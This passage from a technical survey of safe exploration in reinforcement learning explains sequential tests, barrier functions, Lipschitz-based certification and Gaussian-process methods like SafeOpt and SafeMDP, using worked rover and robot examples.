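Often a designer can accept a small failure rate μ, so the learner can't discard a machine at the first sign of damage. For this case, Castellano and colleagues adapted Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each pull, the learner compares how well the limit μ and a lower failure rate μ − ε explain the machine's record. It discards the machine once the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods reaches ln(1/α). The designer chooses ε and α.

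With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each damaging pull adds ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.69 to the score and each harmless pull subtracts about 0.05. The learner discards the machine when the score reaches ln(20) ≈ 3.0, so five damaging pulls among the first 13 are enough. Wald's test can also end by accepting a machine, but this version can only reject, so even a machine with a good record can still be discarded later.

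The test eventually discards every machine whose failure rate is above μ, with probability 1. The expected number of pulls this takes is at most

1 + ln(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the two rates apart. In the example, the limit is about 146 pulls, so a machine just above the permitted rate does damage about 15 times at most, on average, before it goes.

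The test also discards some safe machines. A machine with a failure rate of μ − ε or less has up to an α chance of being discarded. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 keeps more of these machines but raises the limit from 146 pulls to 224. A larger ε speeds up the test but leaves more machines without a guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover failure rates between μ − ε and μ. In simulations by Castellano and colleagues with 1,000 machines, about half of them unsafe, the settings that led to fewer pulls of unsafe machines also discarded more of the safe ones.

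### Separating safety from reward

In a Markov decision process, damage may come several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues address this by adding log(1 − D) to the reward at every step, where D is 1 if the step does damage and 0 otherwise. This term is 0 after a harmless step and minus infinity after a damaging one, so no amount of reward can make up for damage.

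They prove that the value of a policy then splits into two parts: the ordinary expected return, and a barrier function that depends only on damage. The best achievable barrier value, B*(s, a), is always either 0 or minus infinity. It is 0 if some policy can avoid damage for certain after action a in state s, and minus infinity if none can. The learner can therefore work out which pairs are safe without knowing anything about reward. It sets B to 0 everywhere and updates it after each trial:

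B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where d is the observed damage, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

This carries out the crossing-out procedure for the viability kernel, using experience instead of a known transition rule. In state 4 of the spaceship model, the learner has to crash three times, once with each action, before B is minus infinity for every action there. The next time an action takes the ship from state 3 to state 4, the learner rules out that action too, without another crash.

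The expected number of trials before B is correct everywhere is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1),

where L is the longest delay before damage can show and ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero. With 1,600 pairs and L = 1, the limit is about 24,000 trials if outcomes are certain, and 24 million if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It also assumes that the learner can test any pair at any time, which is possible in a simulator but not for a rover that has to drive to each test.

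The "almost sure certainty" in the paper's title refers to what the learner eventually knows. Castellano and colleagues say that "unsafe events during training are unavoidable" in their approach because it starts without a model. Their theorems limit how many unsafe actions the learner takes, but a limit of 80 failures doesn't help an operator who has only one rover.

Their own experiment shows how many trials exhaustive exploration can take. A simulated robot moved at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing positions, headings and actions into discrete values gave 28,224 state-action pairs, and the robot spent two million episodes learning the barrier, each ending after 100 steps or at the first collision. A second learner then used the finished barrier to learn a route to a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while ordinary Q-learning reached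 it in 49 of 100, even after 50,000 episodes. This comparison is good evidence that a known barrier helps, but it leaves out the collisions in the two million earlier episodes and doesn't show that a barrier can be learned from scratch with few trials or failures.

### Fewer failures through smoothness

Heim and colleagues can't guarantee safety until their safety measure has converged. They also prove that if the learner samples every state-action pair at random without end, its estimate falls to the correct value, 0, for every pair that makes failure unavoidable. As with the barrier, the correct estimates spread backwards, first to states from which every action fails at once, then to states one step earlier. To get the viable pairs right as well, the learner has to start with estimates that are too high, which Heim and colleagues point out encourages visits to the failure set.

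Their practical method therefore gives up the convergence guarantee. Its Gaussian process assumes that the measure varies smoothly. The learner tries only actions that already look safe enough, and among these it picks the one it is least certain about. In a continuous version of the spaceship, the estimate was close to the truth after 250 samples, with a failure rate of 8%, or about 20 crashes. A simulated running robot had the same failure rate after 500 samples.

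The running robot failed most where the smoothness assumption did not hold. Along most of the boundary of the viable set, the measure shrank gradually, and the learner could locate the boundary with few or no failures, but along one edge the measure dropped suddenly, and the learner had to locate the boundary by failing repeatedly. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small legged robots.

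*Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) limits the number of bad trials in a different problem. The system's controller is already fixed, so there are no actions left to choose, and the system returns to a resting point after small disturbances. Shen, Bichuch and Mallada want to know how large a disturbance can be before the system no longer returns. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does return.

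The usual approach looks for an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. Shen and colleagues look for a recurrent set, which the system may leave as long as it comes back within k steps. They prove that, under mild conditions, a closed and bounded set around the resting point is recurrent if and only if it lies within the region of attraction. This allows a simple search:

1. Start with a large sphere around the resting point.
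2. Pick a random state in the sphere and run the system from there for k steps.
3. If the system doesn't come back into the sphere, shrink the sphere until its surface lies a distance ε inside that state. Then pick another state.
4. If the sphere becomes too small, double k and start again.

A counter-example is a state from which the system doesn't return within k steps. Each one reduces the radius by at least ε, so a sphere with initial radius b can produce at most b/ε of them before k has to double. The total is at most (b/ε) log₂ k̄, where k̄ is a number of steps that is always enough. For example, b = 5, ε = 0.1 and k̄ = 50 give a limit of 282 counter-examples. In some of these cases the system may only be slow to return, but on a real machine others would be crashes.

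In a test on a two-dimensional system, a single sphere needed 14 counter-examples in 7,024 samples, but it covered only part of the region. Ten polyhedra with different centres fitted the region well but needed 370 counter-examples in 46,819 samples.

The limit applies to counter-examples, not samples, so here too the learner can't determine whether more failures will follow. Shen and colleagues knew when to stop their test runs only because they had mapped the true region separately. The method also extrapolates, although it has no dynamics model. One counter-example removes every state further out, including many that may be safe, and most of the remaining states were never tried. The proof that the search ends with a correct set assumes that the system's speed and direction change only gradually from one state to the next, so that any error covers a region large enough for random sampling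 to hit eventually.

### Learners that can never finish exploring

The rover has a finite number of pairs to test, but a learner that must do well in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate has no finite list to complete. Cohen and colleagues proved that such a learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof begins by showing that such a learner must try everything infinitely often. Suppose that some situation keeps recurring, and that the learner tries a certain plan in it 50 times and never again. A second world could be identical except that the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The learner sees the same evidence in both worlds, so it never makes the 51st attempt in the second world either, and it permanently falls short of the best possible reward there. This contradicts the requirement that it eventually do well in every computable world. The argument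 works for any plan and any number of attempts.

If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the learner has at most a 5% chance of surviving 2,995 attempts, the same figure as in the test of a single state-action pair. Unlike in that test, the attempts here never stop, so the chance of survival falls towards zero.

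The learner avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. The paper defines this to mean that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would destroy the learner with at least some fixed probability. Destruction therefore also counts as inaccessible if its probability falls towards zero over time.

Three well-known algorithms of this kind, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even in a world where some course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever, so the theorem's conclusion holds for them there even though its assumption fails. Another version of the theorem covers learners that need to approach the best reward only on average over time, as Thompson sampling and BayesExp do. For them, either destruction happens or it stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it may continue but their share of all time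 steps shrinks toward zero.

Researchers already knew that learners fall into traps if they must keep their total loss small compared with the best policy from the start. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes a much weaker aim, but a learner with that aim still falls into traps.

The theorem doesn't cover a learner that may decide an experiment isn't worth making. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable worlds by their prior probability and maximises its expected reward, may stop exploring for this reason. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller agent of the same type. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59.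 If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the agent would expect to lose more than it gains by trying again.

The agent may be wrong to stop, since the second action might have started giving reward at step 101. It accepts that risk because of its prior beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its safety depends on whether those beliefs lead it to avoid real dangers. Cohen and colleagues' own proposal doesn't rely on such beliefs for safety, because their agent leaves all exploration to a mentor.

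## Extending safety to nearby states with a known limit on change

Exhaustive exploration costs so much because a result in one place counts for nothing anywhere else. The simplest assumption that changes this is a limit on how fast safety can vary with distance. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant, L. For the rover, it means that for any two cells s and s′,

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

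where g is the safety margin and d is the distance in metres. Once the rover has measured g(s), it knows that the margin at s′ is at least g(s) − L · d(s, s′). This is 0 or more for every cell within g(s)/L of s, so one reading certifies all of those cells.

If L is 0.1 per metre and the rover measures 0.35 at its landing point in the centre of the seed, every cell whose centre lies within 3.5 metres of that point is safe. This covers 37 cells, 28 of them outside the seed. Without extrapolation, the same measurement covers only the landing cell, which was already known to be safe.

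The rover can now drive three cells in any direction, take another reading and certify another disc. Suppose the margin is 0.35 everywhere and the field is divided into sixteen blocks of 5 by 5 cells, with the landing point at the centre of one. A reading at the centre of a block certifies the whole block, and one more reading on the way lets the rover reach the next centre safely. So 31 readings certify all 400 cells.

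The saving depends on the size of the margins. A reading of 0.05 certifies a radius of half a metre, which contains only the rover's own cell. If every margin in the field were 0.05, the rover would never leave its seed, even though the whole field would be safe. Setting L too high also shrinks the discs. At L = 0.2, the reading of 0.35 certifies 9 cells instead of 37. Setting L too low removes the safety guarantee.

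### Noisy readings and the way back

If readings contain noise, the learner replaces g(s) with a lower confidence bound l(s), a value that the true margin is very unlikely to fall below. It certifies a state s if some state s′ in the certified set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold (0 for the rover). If the reading of 0.35 could be wrong by 0.1 either way, the lower bound is 0.25 and the radius is 2.5 metres, which contains 21 cells instead of 37. The proof of safety takes one line. As long as the confidence bounds hold, g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The designer therefore chooses bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

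In each round, Turchetta and colleagues admit a state that passes the distance test only if the learner can also reach it in one step and return to the certified set through states that pass the test too. The learner finds the states from which one action leads back to the certified set, then the states one action away from those, and so on. The return path may include states the learner has never visited. For example, a rover that can drop down a ledge but not climb it may enter the cell below only if a ramp leads back up and every cell of the ramp has passed the distance test. On the field without ledges, all 28 new cells enter the certified set within two rounds, because none is more than two moves from the seed.

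When moves have random outcomes, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* allows a move only if every state the learner could end up in is safe and has a guaranteed way to return. If a rover driving east might skid into the cell on either side of its target, all three cells must meet both conditions.

### Unknown transitions

The distance test above assumes that the learner knows where its actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, by Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, drops this assumption and applies the limit on change to the transitions. A state counts as safe if the learner can return from it to the seed, so the learner must avoid getting stuck. It has no safety margin to measure.

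The method needs two constants. L_s limits how far the next state can shift per unit of change in the current state, and L_a does the same for a change in the action. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within

L_s · d(s′, s) + L_a · d(a′, a)

of s″. Every recorded transition restricts the outcome in this way, and the learner keeps only the outcomes that satisfy all the restrictions. A state joins the certified set if it has at least one action whose remaining possible outcomes all lie in the set. The learner repeats this until no more states qualify.

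In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre, then gets muddier until, at 9 units, the robot can't move at all. The seed is the firm ground from −3 to 3, and the constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1. Suppose the robot stands at 3, jumps 3 units back and lands at 0. The same jump from position 4 must then land within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0, which is inside the seed. One jump has certified all the ground between 3 and 4, where the robot has never been. (From 4 it would actually land at 1.5.)

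Bıyık and colleagues also compared rules for choosing which safe action the robot should try next. Choosing the action expected to enlarge the certified set the most worked well at first, but the robot later got stuck. In a second simulation, with hills too steep to climb back over, the robot using this rule certified only the ground from −6.2 to 1.7, although everything between −6.6 and 6.6 was safe. It then stayed near one edge, even when they let it run for 2,000 actions. Their own rule picks the action expected to rule out the most outcomes, over all state-action pairs, per step needed to carry it out. This rule did better in both simulations, though on the hills the robot had not certified all the safe ground after 600 actions.

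If the two constants are correct, this method never fails, whereas methods based on confidence bounds allow a small probability of failure. But this method requires a deterministic world and exact observations.

### SEE and the least uncertain model

Yang and colleagues, who proved that a safe zone can't grow without information about what lies outside it, also ask how much information a limit on change can provide. Their algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), starts with an uncertain model f̂ of the outcomes not yet ruled out and then alternates between two steps:

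1. Find the maximum feasible zone under f̂.
2. Try every pair in this zone, and delete from f̂ every outcome that the results and the constant L rule out.

The second step produces what Yang and colleagues call the least uncertain model. Inside the zone, only the true outcome of each pair remains possible. Outside it, an outcome remains possible only if it belongs to some complete transition rule that agrees with f̂ everywhere and never changes faster than L allows. They prove that f̂ can only shrink and the zone can only grow, so in a finite world the process stops after finitely many rounds, at what they call the equilibrium. The zone may still be smaller than the one a learner with perfect knowledge could use, because some uncertainty about the outside can remain.

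Finding the least uncertain model exactly is very hard. The problem can be represented as a graph with one node for every possible transition (s, a, s′). Two nodes are joined if they belong to different state-action pairs and L allows both transitions to be true. A complete transition rule picks one node for each of the N pairs, and it respects L only if all the chosen nodes are joined to one another, forming an N-clique. An outcome can therefore be deleted exactly when its node belongs to no N-clique. Checking every node would also show whether the graph contains an N-clique at all. That question is NP-hard for graphs in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Yang and colleagues don't prove that graphs built from transitions are equally hard, but they know of no polynomial-time method for them.

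The practical version uses a simpler test, which deletes an outcome if some other pair has no possible outcome compatible with it. This test leaves some outcomes that the exact method would delete, but it never deletes the true one if L is large enough. The running time grows with N³M³, where M is the largest number of outcomes listed for any pair.

They tested this version on three simulated tasks and saw no safety violations. In the first, the learner pushed an object along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. All quantities were whole numbers, which gave 6,355 state-action pairs. After eight rounds, SEE had found the entire zone that a learner with perfect knowledge could use. It found 96% of the corresponding zone in ten rounds for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, and 52% in 14 rounds for a pendulum. The pendulum figure may be lower because the equilibrium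 itself was small or because the simpler test had ruled out too few possible outcomes.

The results for the first task depended heavily on the value of L given to the algorithm. The true value was 1.73.

| L given to SEE | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10% added two rounds, and overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. The whole-number grid probably explains why the drop was so sudden. If L is 1.90, the next states of two adjacent pairs can differ by at most one square in each direction, which leaves 9 possibilities. If L is 2.00, they can also differ by two squares in a straight line, which leaves 13. Each pair already had at most 13 possible outcomes, so at L = 2.00 a neighbour's result ruled out far less.

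The starting knowledge mattered just as much. SEE started with the exact transitions within a radius of 2 of the object's resting point. With a radius of 1, it found only 0.44% of the zone. All the starting models for this task were also centred on the true next states, an advantage that a designer working with a real machine would not have.

SEE uses the distance bound to identify which pairs are safe to try, then tries every one of them, so it reduces failures but not the number of trials on safe pairs. It also assumes that the learner can start from any state.

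### Averaging readings from nearby cells

A learner with noisy readings can save trials by letting each reading count for several cells. Murali and colleagues do this in an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP. It estimates the safety of a cell as a weighted average of all readings taken within a distance λ, the bandwidth. Statisticians call this a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. If n readings lie within the bandwidth and all have a weight of 1, the error is at most

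β = Lλ + (σ/n) · √(2(1 + n) · ln(2|S|√(1 + n)/δ)),

where σ measures the noise, |S| is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability that any bound is wrong. The lower confidence bound for the distance test is the estimate minus β.

Murali and colleagues ran simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With these values, β is about 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. β approaches 0.08 but never falls below it, because the first term, Lλ, does not depend on n. Averaging removes the noise in the readings, but some readings may come from up to λ away, where the ground may be slightly different, and taking more readings in the same places doesn't correct this.

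The leftover error makes the learner more cautious. If the margin is the same everywhere on the grid, a margin of 0.08 would be enough to certify an adjacent cell with exact readings, but with this estimator it has to exceed 0.16, however many readings the learner takes. A designer can reduce Lλ by choosing a smaller bandwidth, but then fewer readings count for each cell. Once the bandwidth is smaller than the distance between cells, every cell needs its own readings again.

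Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most D|S|N moves, where D is the length of the longest shortest path between certified cells, |S| is the number of cells, and N is the number of readings needed to bring the error down to a chosen level. For an error of 0.1 on the 400-cell grid, N is 97. With D = 38, the distance between opposite corners, the limit is about 1.5 million moves. Real runs need far fewer because the calculation ignores the readings that neighbouring cells share, but the limit still grows with the number of cells.

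The estimator's main advantage is that it needs little computation. The algorithm keeps a running total for each cell and updates only the cells near a new reading, so the work per reading stays constant. The usual alternative, a Gaussian process, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of readings. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time. SNO-MDP, which uses Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds. CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations and SNO-MDP had one, a difference too small to show that either is safer.

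Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states, almost three times as many as SNO-MDP's 674. The grid has only 1,600 cells, however, so 1,979 can't be the number of different safe cells. Even with a corrected count, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because they ran SNO-MDP with a rule that stops expanding the safe set early if the best policy no longer leads towards the set's edge.

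An earlier experiment suggests that averaging certifies a smaller safe set in the long run. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of estimator to tune the controller of a simulated robot arm, and compared it with SafeOpt, which uses Gaussian processes. The averaging method's safe set grew faster at first but stopped growing within 60 trials. SafeOpt's continued to grow and was larger after 400. By the end, SafeOpt needed about an hour to choose the next trial, while the averaging method needed 12.3 seconds. Baumann and colleagues recommend SafeOpt when computing time is plentiful, the problem has few dimensions and the user needs the largest possible safe set. Murali and colleagues likewise acknowledge that CoLSAFE-MDP expands more cautiously and needs more iterations.

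### Continuous motion

A limit on change can also certify states as safe for a machine that moves continuously. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, record the machine's state, the control it applied and the resulting velocity (the rate at which the state changed). At a new state, the same control must produce a velocity that differs from the recorded one by at most the limit L times the distance between the two states. For each direction the machine might need to move, the method finds the worst velocity that each record allows, then chooses the record whose worst case is best. Choi and colleagues prove that the resulting safe set lies inside the true one.

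They tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward as it changes from hovering to forward flight. The method started with a small safe region and a backup controller that could hold the aircraft there. After 20 rounds of test flights, the certified set covered 51.6% of the true safe set, and no flight had been unsafe. The one-second flights totaled about seven minutes and supplied 43,000 data points. The grid on which Choi and colleagues computed the safe set had almost a million points, so extrapolation clearly saved trials here. However, the state consisted of only three numbers (airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt), and each round still took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

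### The number of dimensions

Most machines take more than three numbers to describe. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, whose state includes ten numbers: three angles, three angular velocities, three linear velocities and its height. Each additional dimension multiplies the number of readings that a distance bound requires.

Suppose each state is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the learner takes readings on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. This takes 10² = 100 readings in two dimensions and 10⁶, or a million, in six. In the quadrotor's ten dimensions it takes 10 billion, which would take over 300 years at one reading per second. Each reading also has to certify a larger radius in higher dimensions, because the corners of a grid cell are further from its centre. The radius must be at least 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.12 in six.

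However the readings are arranged, the learner needs at least 190,000 of them to certify a six-dimensional cube if each certifies a radius of 0.1, because each covers at most about five millionths of the cube's volume. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) describes the same growth in the problem of finding the highest point of a function when the searcher knows only L. The best guaranteed method is essentially a grid search, because any gap between the readings could contain a peak. A learner that has to certify the whole space faces the same difficulty, because any gap could contain an unsafe state.

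Bıyık and colleagues similarly write that their own algorithm "does not extrapolate from data" to produce its guarantees and must therefore explore the whole boundary of the safe set, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the broad sense used here, their algorithm does extrapolate, but only to states near those where the robot has already acted. In ten dimensions, almost all states are far from any measurement.

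Knowing more about how the machine works can reduce the number of readings. Choi and colleagues allow a separate limit for the effect of each coordinate on each part of the velocity. They compared different kinds of limit in a two-dimensional test and found that tighter limits generally gave larger safe sets. If a designer knew that two of six coordinates had no effect on safety, the grid would need 10,000 readings instead of a million.

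## Predicting safety with Gaussian processes

A distance bound allows for the possibility that the safety margin could fall as fast as L permits just beyond each reading. If a rover has measured the same margin in ten cells in a row, a sudden drop in the eleventh seems unlikely, but the bound does not account for this. A Gaussian process does, because it combines all the readings in one estimate. But it requires the designer to assume more about how safety varies than a single limit on its rate of change.

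### From readings to a certificate

The assumption takes the form of a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how closely the safety values at two points are related before the learner has any data. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the points, v is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ.

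Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the learner has a list y of readings, each with noise of variance σ². Let K be the table of kernel values between the measured points, and k(x) the list of kernel values between those points and a new point x. The posterior mean and variance at x, which are the prediction and its uncertainty once the readings are in, are then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = v − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

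where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation s(x) is close to 0 next to an accurate reading and returns to √v far away. It depends on where the learner has measured, but not on what it found there.

The learner certifies x if

μ(x) − β · s(x) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold and β is a multiplier that sets how cautious the learner is.

Take v = 1, h = 0, β = 2 and a single exact reading of 1. At a point whose correlation with the measured point is c, the posterior mean is c and the standard deviation is √(1 − c²). The rule therefore requires c ≥ 2√(1 − c²), or c² ≥ 0.8. Since c² = exp(−d²/ℓ²), this holds for

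d ≤ ℓ · √ln(1.25) ≈ 0.47ℓ.

If the designer of the rover sets ℓ to 10 metres, this reading certifies the 69 cells within 4.7 metres. If the designer sets ℓ to 5 metres, it certifies only 21. The difference comes entirely from the designer's assumption about ℓ, since the ground and the reading are the same in both cases. The certified distance also depends on the reading and on β. A reading of 2 increases it from 0.47ℓ to 0.83ℓ, while keeping the original reading and raising β to 3 reduces it to 0.32ℓ.

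If the rover then drives to the edge of the certified ground, 0.47ℓ away, and again measures 1, the certified ground reaches 1.08ℓ from the start in that direction. The second reading adds more ground than the first because the prediction combines both, and two equal readings close together suggest that the ground is level.

Whether β = 2 is large enough depends on the RKHS norm of the safety function, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. Functions that bend sharply within a distance of ℓ have a large norm. After one exact reading of 1, the lowest value that a function of norm B can take at x is μ(x) − √(B² − 1) · s(x), so β = 2 covers every function with a norm up to √5, or about 2.24. A function that drops from 1 to 0 within 0.2ℓ has a norm of about 5. To cover functions of that norm, the designer needs β = 4.9, and can then certify only points within 0.20ℓ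 of the reading.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this kind of prediction into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It applies to problems where the learner repeatedly picks an option from a finite set and earlier picks don't restrict later ones. One example is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns help and others might hurt. A single unknown function f measures both how good an option is and whether it is safe, and the learner must never try an option x with f(x) below a threshold h.

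The learner starts from a safe seed and repeats five steps:

1. For every option, compute a confidence interval from l(x) = μ(x) − β · s(x) to u(x) = μ(x) + β · s(x). Keep only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that option, so that no interval ever widens.
2. Certify every option x′ that passes the distance test for noisy readings, l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, from some certified option x.
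3. Find the expanders, which are the certified options that might enlarge the certified set. An option x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified option x′.
4. Find the candidate optima, which are the certified options that might still be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set.
5. Among the expanders and candidate optima, try the option with the widest interval.

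For example, let h = 0 and L = 0.1, and suppose the only uncertified option is at a distance of 7 from each of three certified options. Their intervals are 0.2 to 0.9 for A, 0.5 to 0.6 for B and 0.1 to 0.4 for C. A is an expander because 0.9 − 0.1 × 7 is above 0, but B and C are not. A and B are candidate optima because their upper bounds exceed 0.5, the highest lower bound. C can neither be the best option nor help certify another, so the learner has no reason to try it. The learner tries A, which has a wider interval than B.

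Sui and colleagues point out that the learner can also certify an option whenever that option's own lower bound is above h, as in the worked example. Many later methods certify options this way.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the learner finds a nearly optimal option after a limited number of trials. "Nearly optimal" means within ε of the best option that a learner could reach by certifying options step by step from the seed, knowing f only to within ε. A better option may exist that such a learner could not reach. The theorem assumes that the seed is safe, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that the designer knows a correct Lipschitz constant and a correct upper bound B on the RKHS norm. With a finite set of options and most common kernels, every function has a finite norm, so a correct B always exists, but the designer still has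 to know one.

*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) used a Gaussian process to separate safe regions from unsafe ones, with an upper bound on the probability of failure. The goal was to learn about the whole safe region rather than to find the best point in it.

### How information gain limits the number of trials

The number of trials in SafeOpt's theorem depends on the information gain γ_t, the most information that any t readings could give about f. A reading at a point with standard deviation s gives ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) units of information, so measuring a point that the model already predicts well adds little.

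Suppose the learner takes one reading at each of 100 points, with a prior variance of 1 and σ = 0.1. If the values at different points are unrelated, each reading adds 2.3 units of information, for a total gain of 231. If all points share the same value, the learner is measuring one number 100 times, and the total gain is only 4.6. Smooth functions lie between these extremes. The smoother the function, the more each reading reveals about other points, and the sooner further readings add little information.

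SafeOpt always tries the widest interval among the expanders and candidate optima. While that interval is wide, each trial supplies a lot of information, and the total cannot exceed γ_t, so the interval has to shrink. As long as the certified set stays the same, T trials bring its width down to at most

√(Cβ²γ/T), where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

Once the width falls below ε, either the certified set grows or the learner has finished. Each time the set grows, it gains at least one option, so with N reachable options this can happen at most N + 1 times. The process therefore takes at most about Cβ²γ(N + 1)/ε² trials.

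This worst-case limit is very loose. For 400 options with ε = σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 4 × 10¹⁴ trials even in the most favourable case, where all the options share one value. It is this large partly because SafeOpt's theorem requires a very large β. The limit also grows with the number of options, because the proof allows for the certified set growing by only one option at a time.

### Systems that have to travel

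A rover cannot jump straight to the cell that SafeOpt would pick. Turchetta and colleagues adapted SafeOpt to such systems and called the result SafeMDP. SafeMDP adds a cell to the certified set only if the cell also meets conditions on reaching it and getting back. Among the certified cells that might enlarge the set, the learner picks the one with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest path through certified cells and takes a reading. The conditions guarantee that such a path exists. The seed must meet them too, so it can't consist of two separate safe patches unless a safe path connects them.

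SafeMDP has no reward to maximise, so it has no candidate optima. Its theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it can safely reach and return from, up to accuracy ε. GoOSE, a later algorithm, certifies only what a given task requires.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, using real terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with one cell per square metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 for extra safety. Their Gaussian process modelled the height of the ground, with a length scale of 14.5 metres. The slope of a move is the difference between two heights, so the model also gave a prediction and an uncertainty for the slope of every move.

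The rover took 525 readings in an area of 8,400 cells and explored over 80% of the part it could safely reach. It stayed out of a crater that it could not have left. Without the condition on getting back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it tried to cross the crater's edge and made an unsafe move. When it picked the most uncertain safe move instead of looking for expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area with the same number of readings.

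However, the test does not confirm the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues used a constant multiplier instead of the growing one in their proof. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good coverage at this resolution.

### Choosing trials without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt needs the constant L to decide which points are expanders, even when the learner certifies points by their own lower bounds. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for L. Its learner picks the certified point whose reading would reveal most about whether some other point is safe.

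Bottero and colleagues measure uncertainty about a point's safety by its entropy, which is 0.69 if the point is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and 0.06 if it is 99% likely to be safe. For each certified point x and each other point z, the learner estimates how much a reading at x would reduce the entropy at z on average. It then tries the x from the pair with the largest estimated reduction. In that pair, z usually lies outside the certified set and x lies near the set's edge. The method works with continuous settings because the calculation doesn't need a grid of options. In one simulation, it steadily enlarged a safe set in five dimensions. They consider SafeOpt and similar methods difficult to use in more than three.

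They compared the method with StageOpt, which explores as SafeOpt does but searches for the best option only afterwards. Over 100 randomly drawn two-dimensional functions, their method certified at least as much of the space per trial as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. The two methods had similar rates of safety violations.

Another test showed why L is hard to set. The safety function was e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is far above the threshold of 0 for negative x and approaches 0.05 for large x. When L was too low, StageOpt treated almost every point as an expander and wasted trials in regions that were clearly safe. When L was too high, it ran out of expanders as soon as the predicted margin became small. A wrong L affected only the choice of trials, because both methods used the Gaussian process alone to certify points as safe.

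Without L, it is harder to define in advance what the learner should reach. SafeOpt's theorem compares the learner with a fixed set of reachable options. Bottero and colleagues prove only that if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. Their method also extrapolates as much as SafeOpt does, since it still assumes smoothness through the kernel.

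### Gaps that the predictions cannot cross

The posterior returns to the prior far from every reading. In the worked example, the posterior mean at a distance of 3ℓ is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the lower bound is about −2. Even a reading of 10, which is ten prior standard deviations above the mean, certifies points as safe only out to 1.8ℓ, instead of 0.47ℓ.

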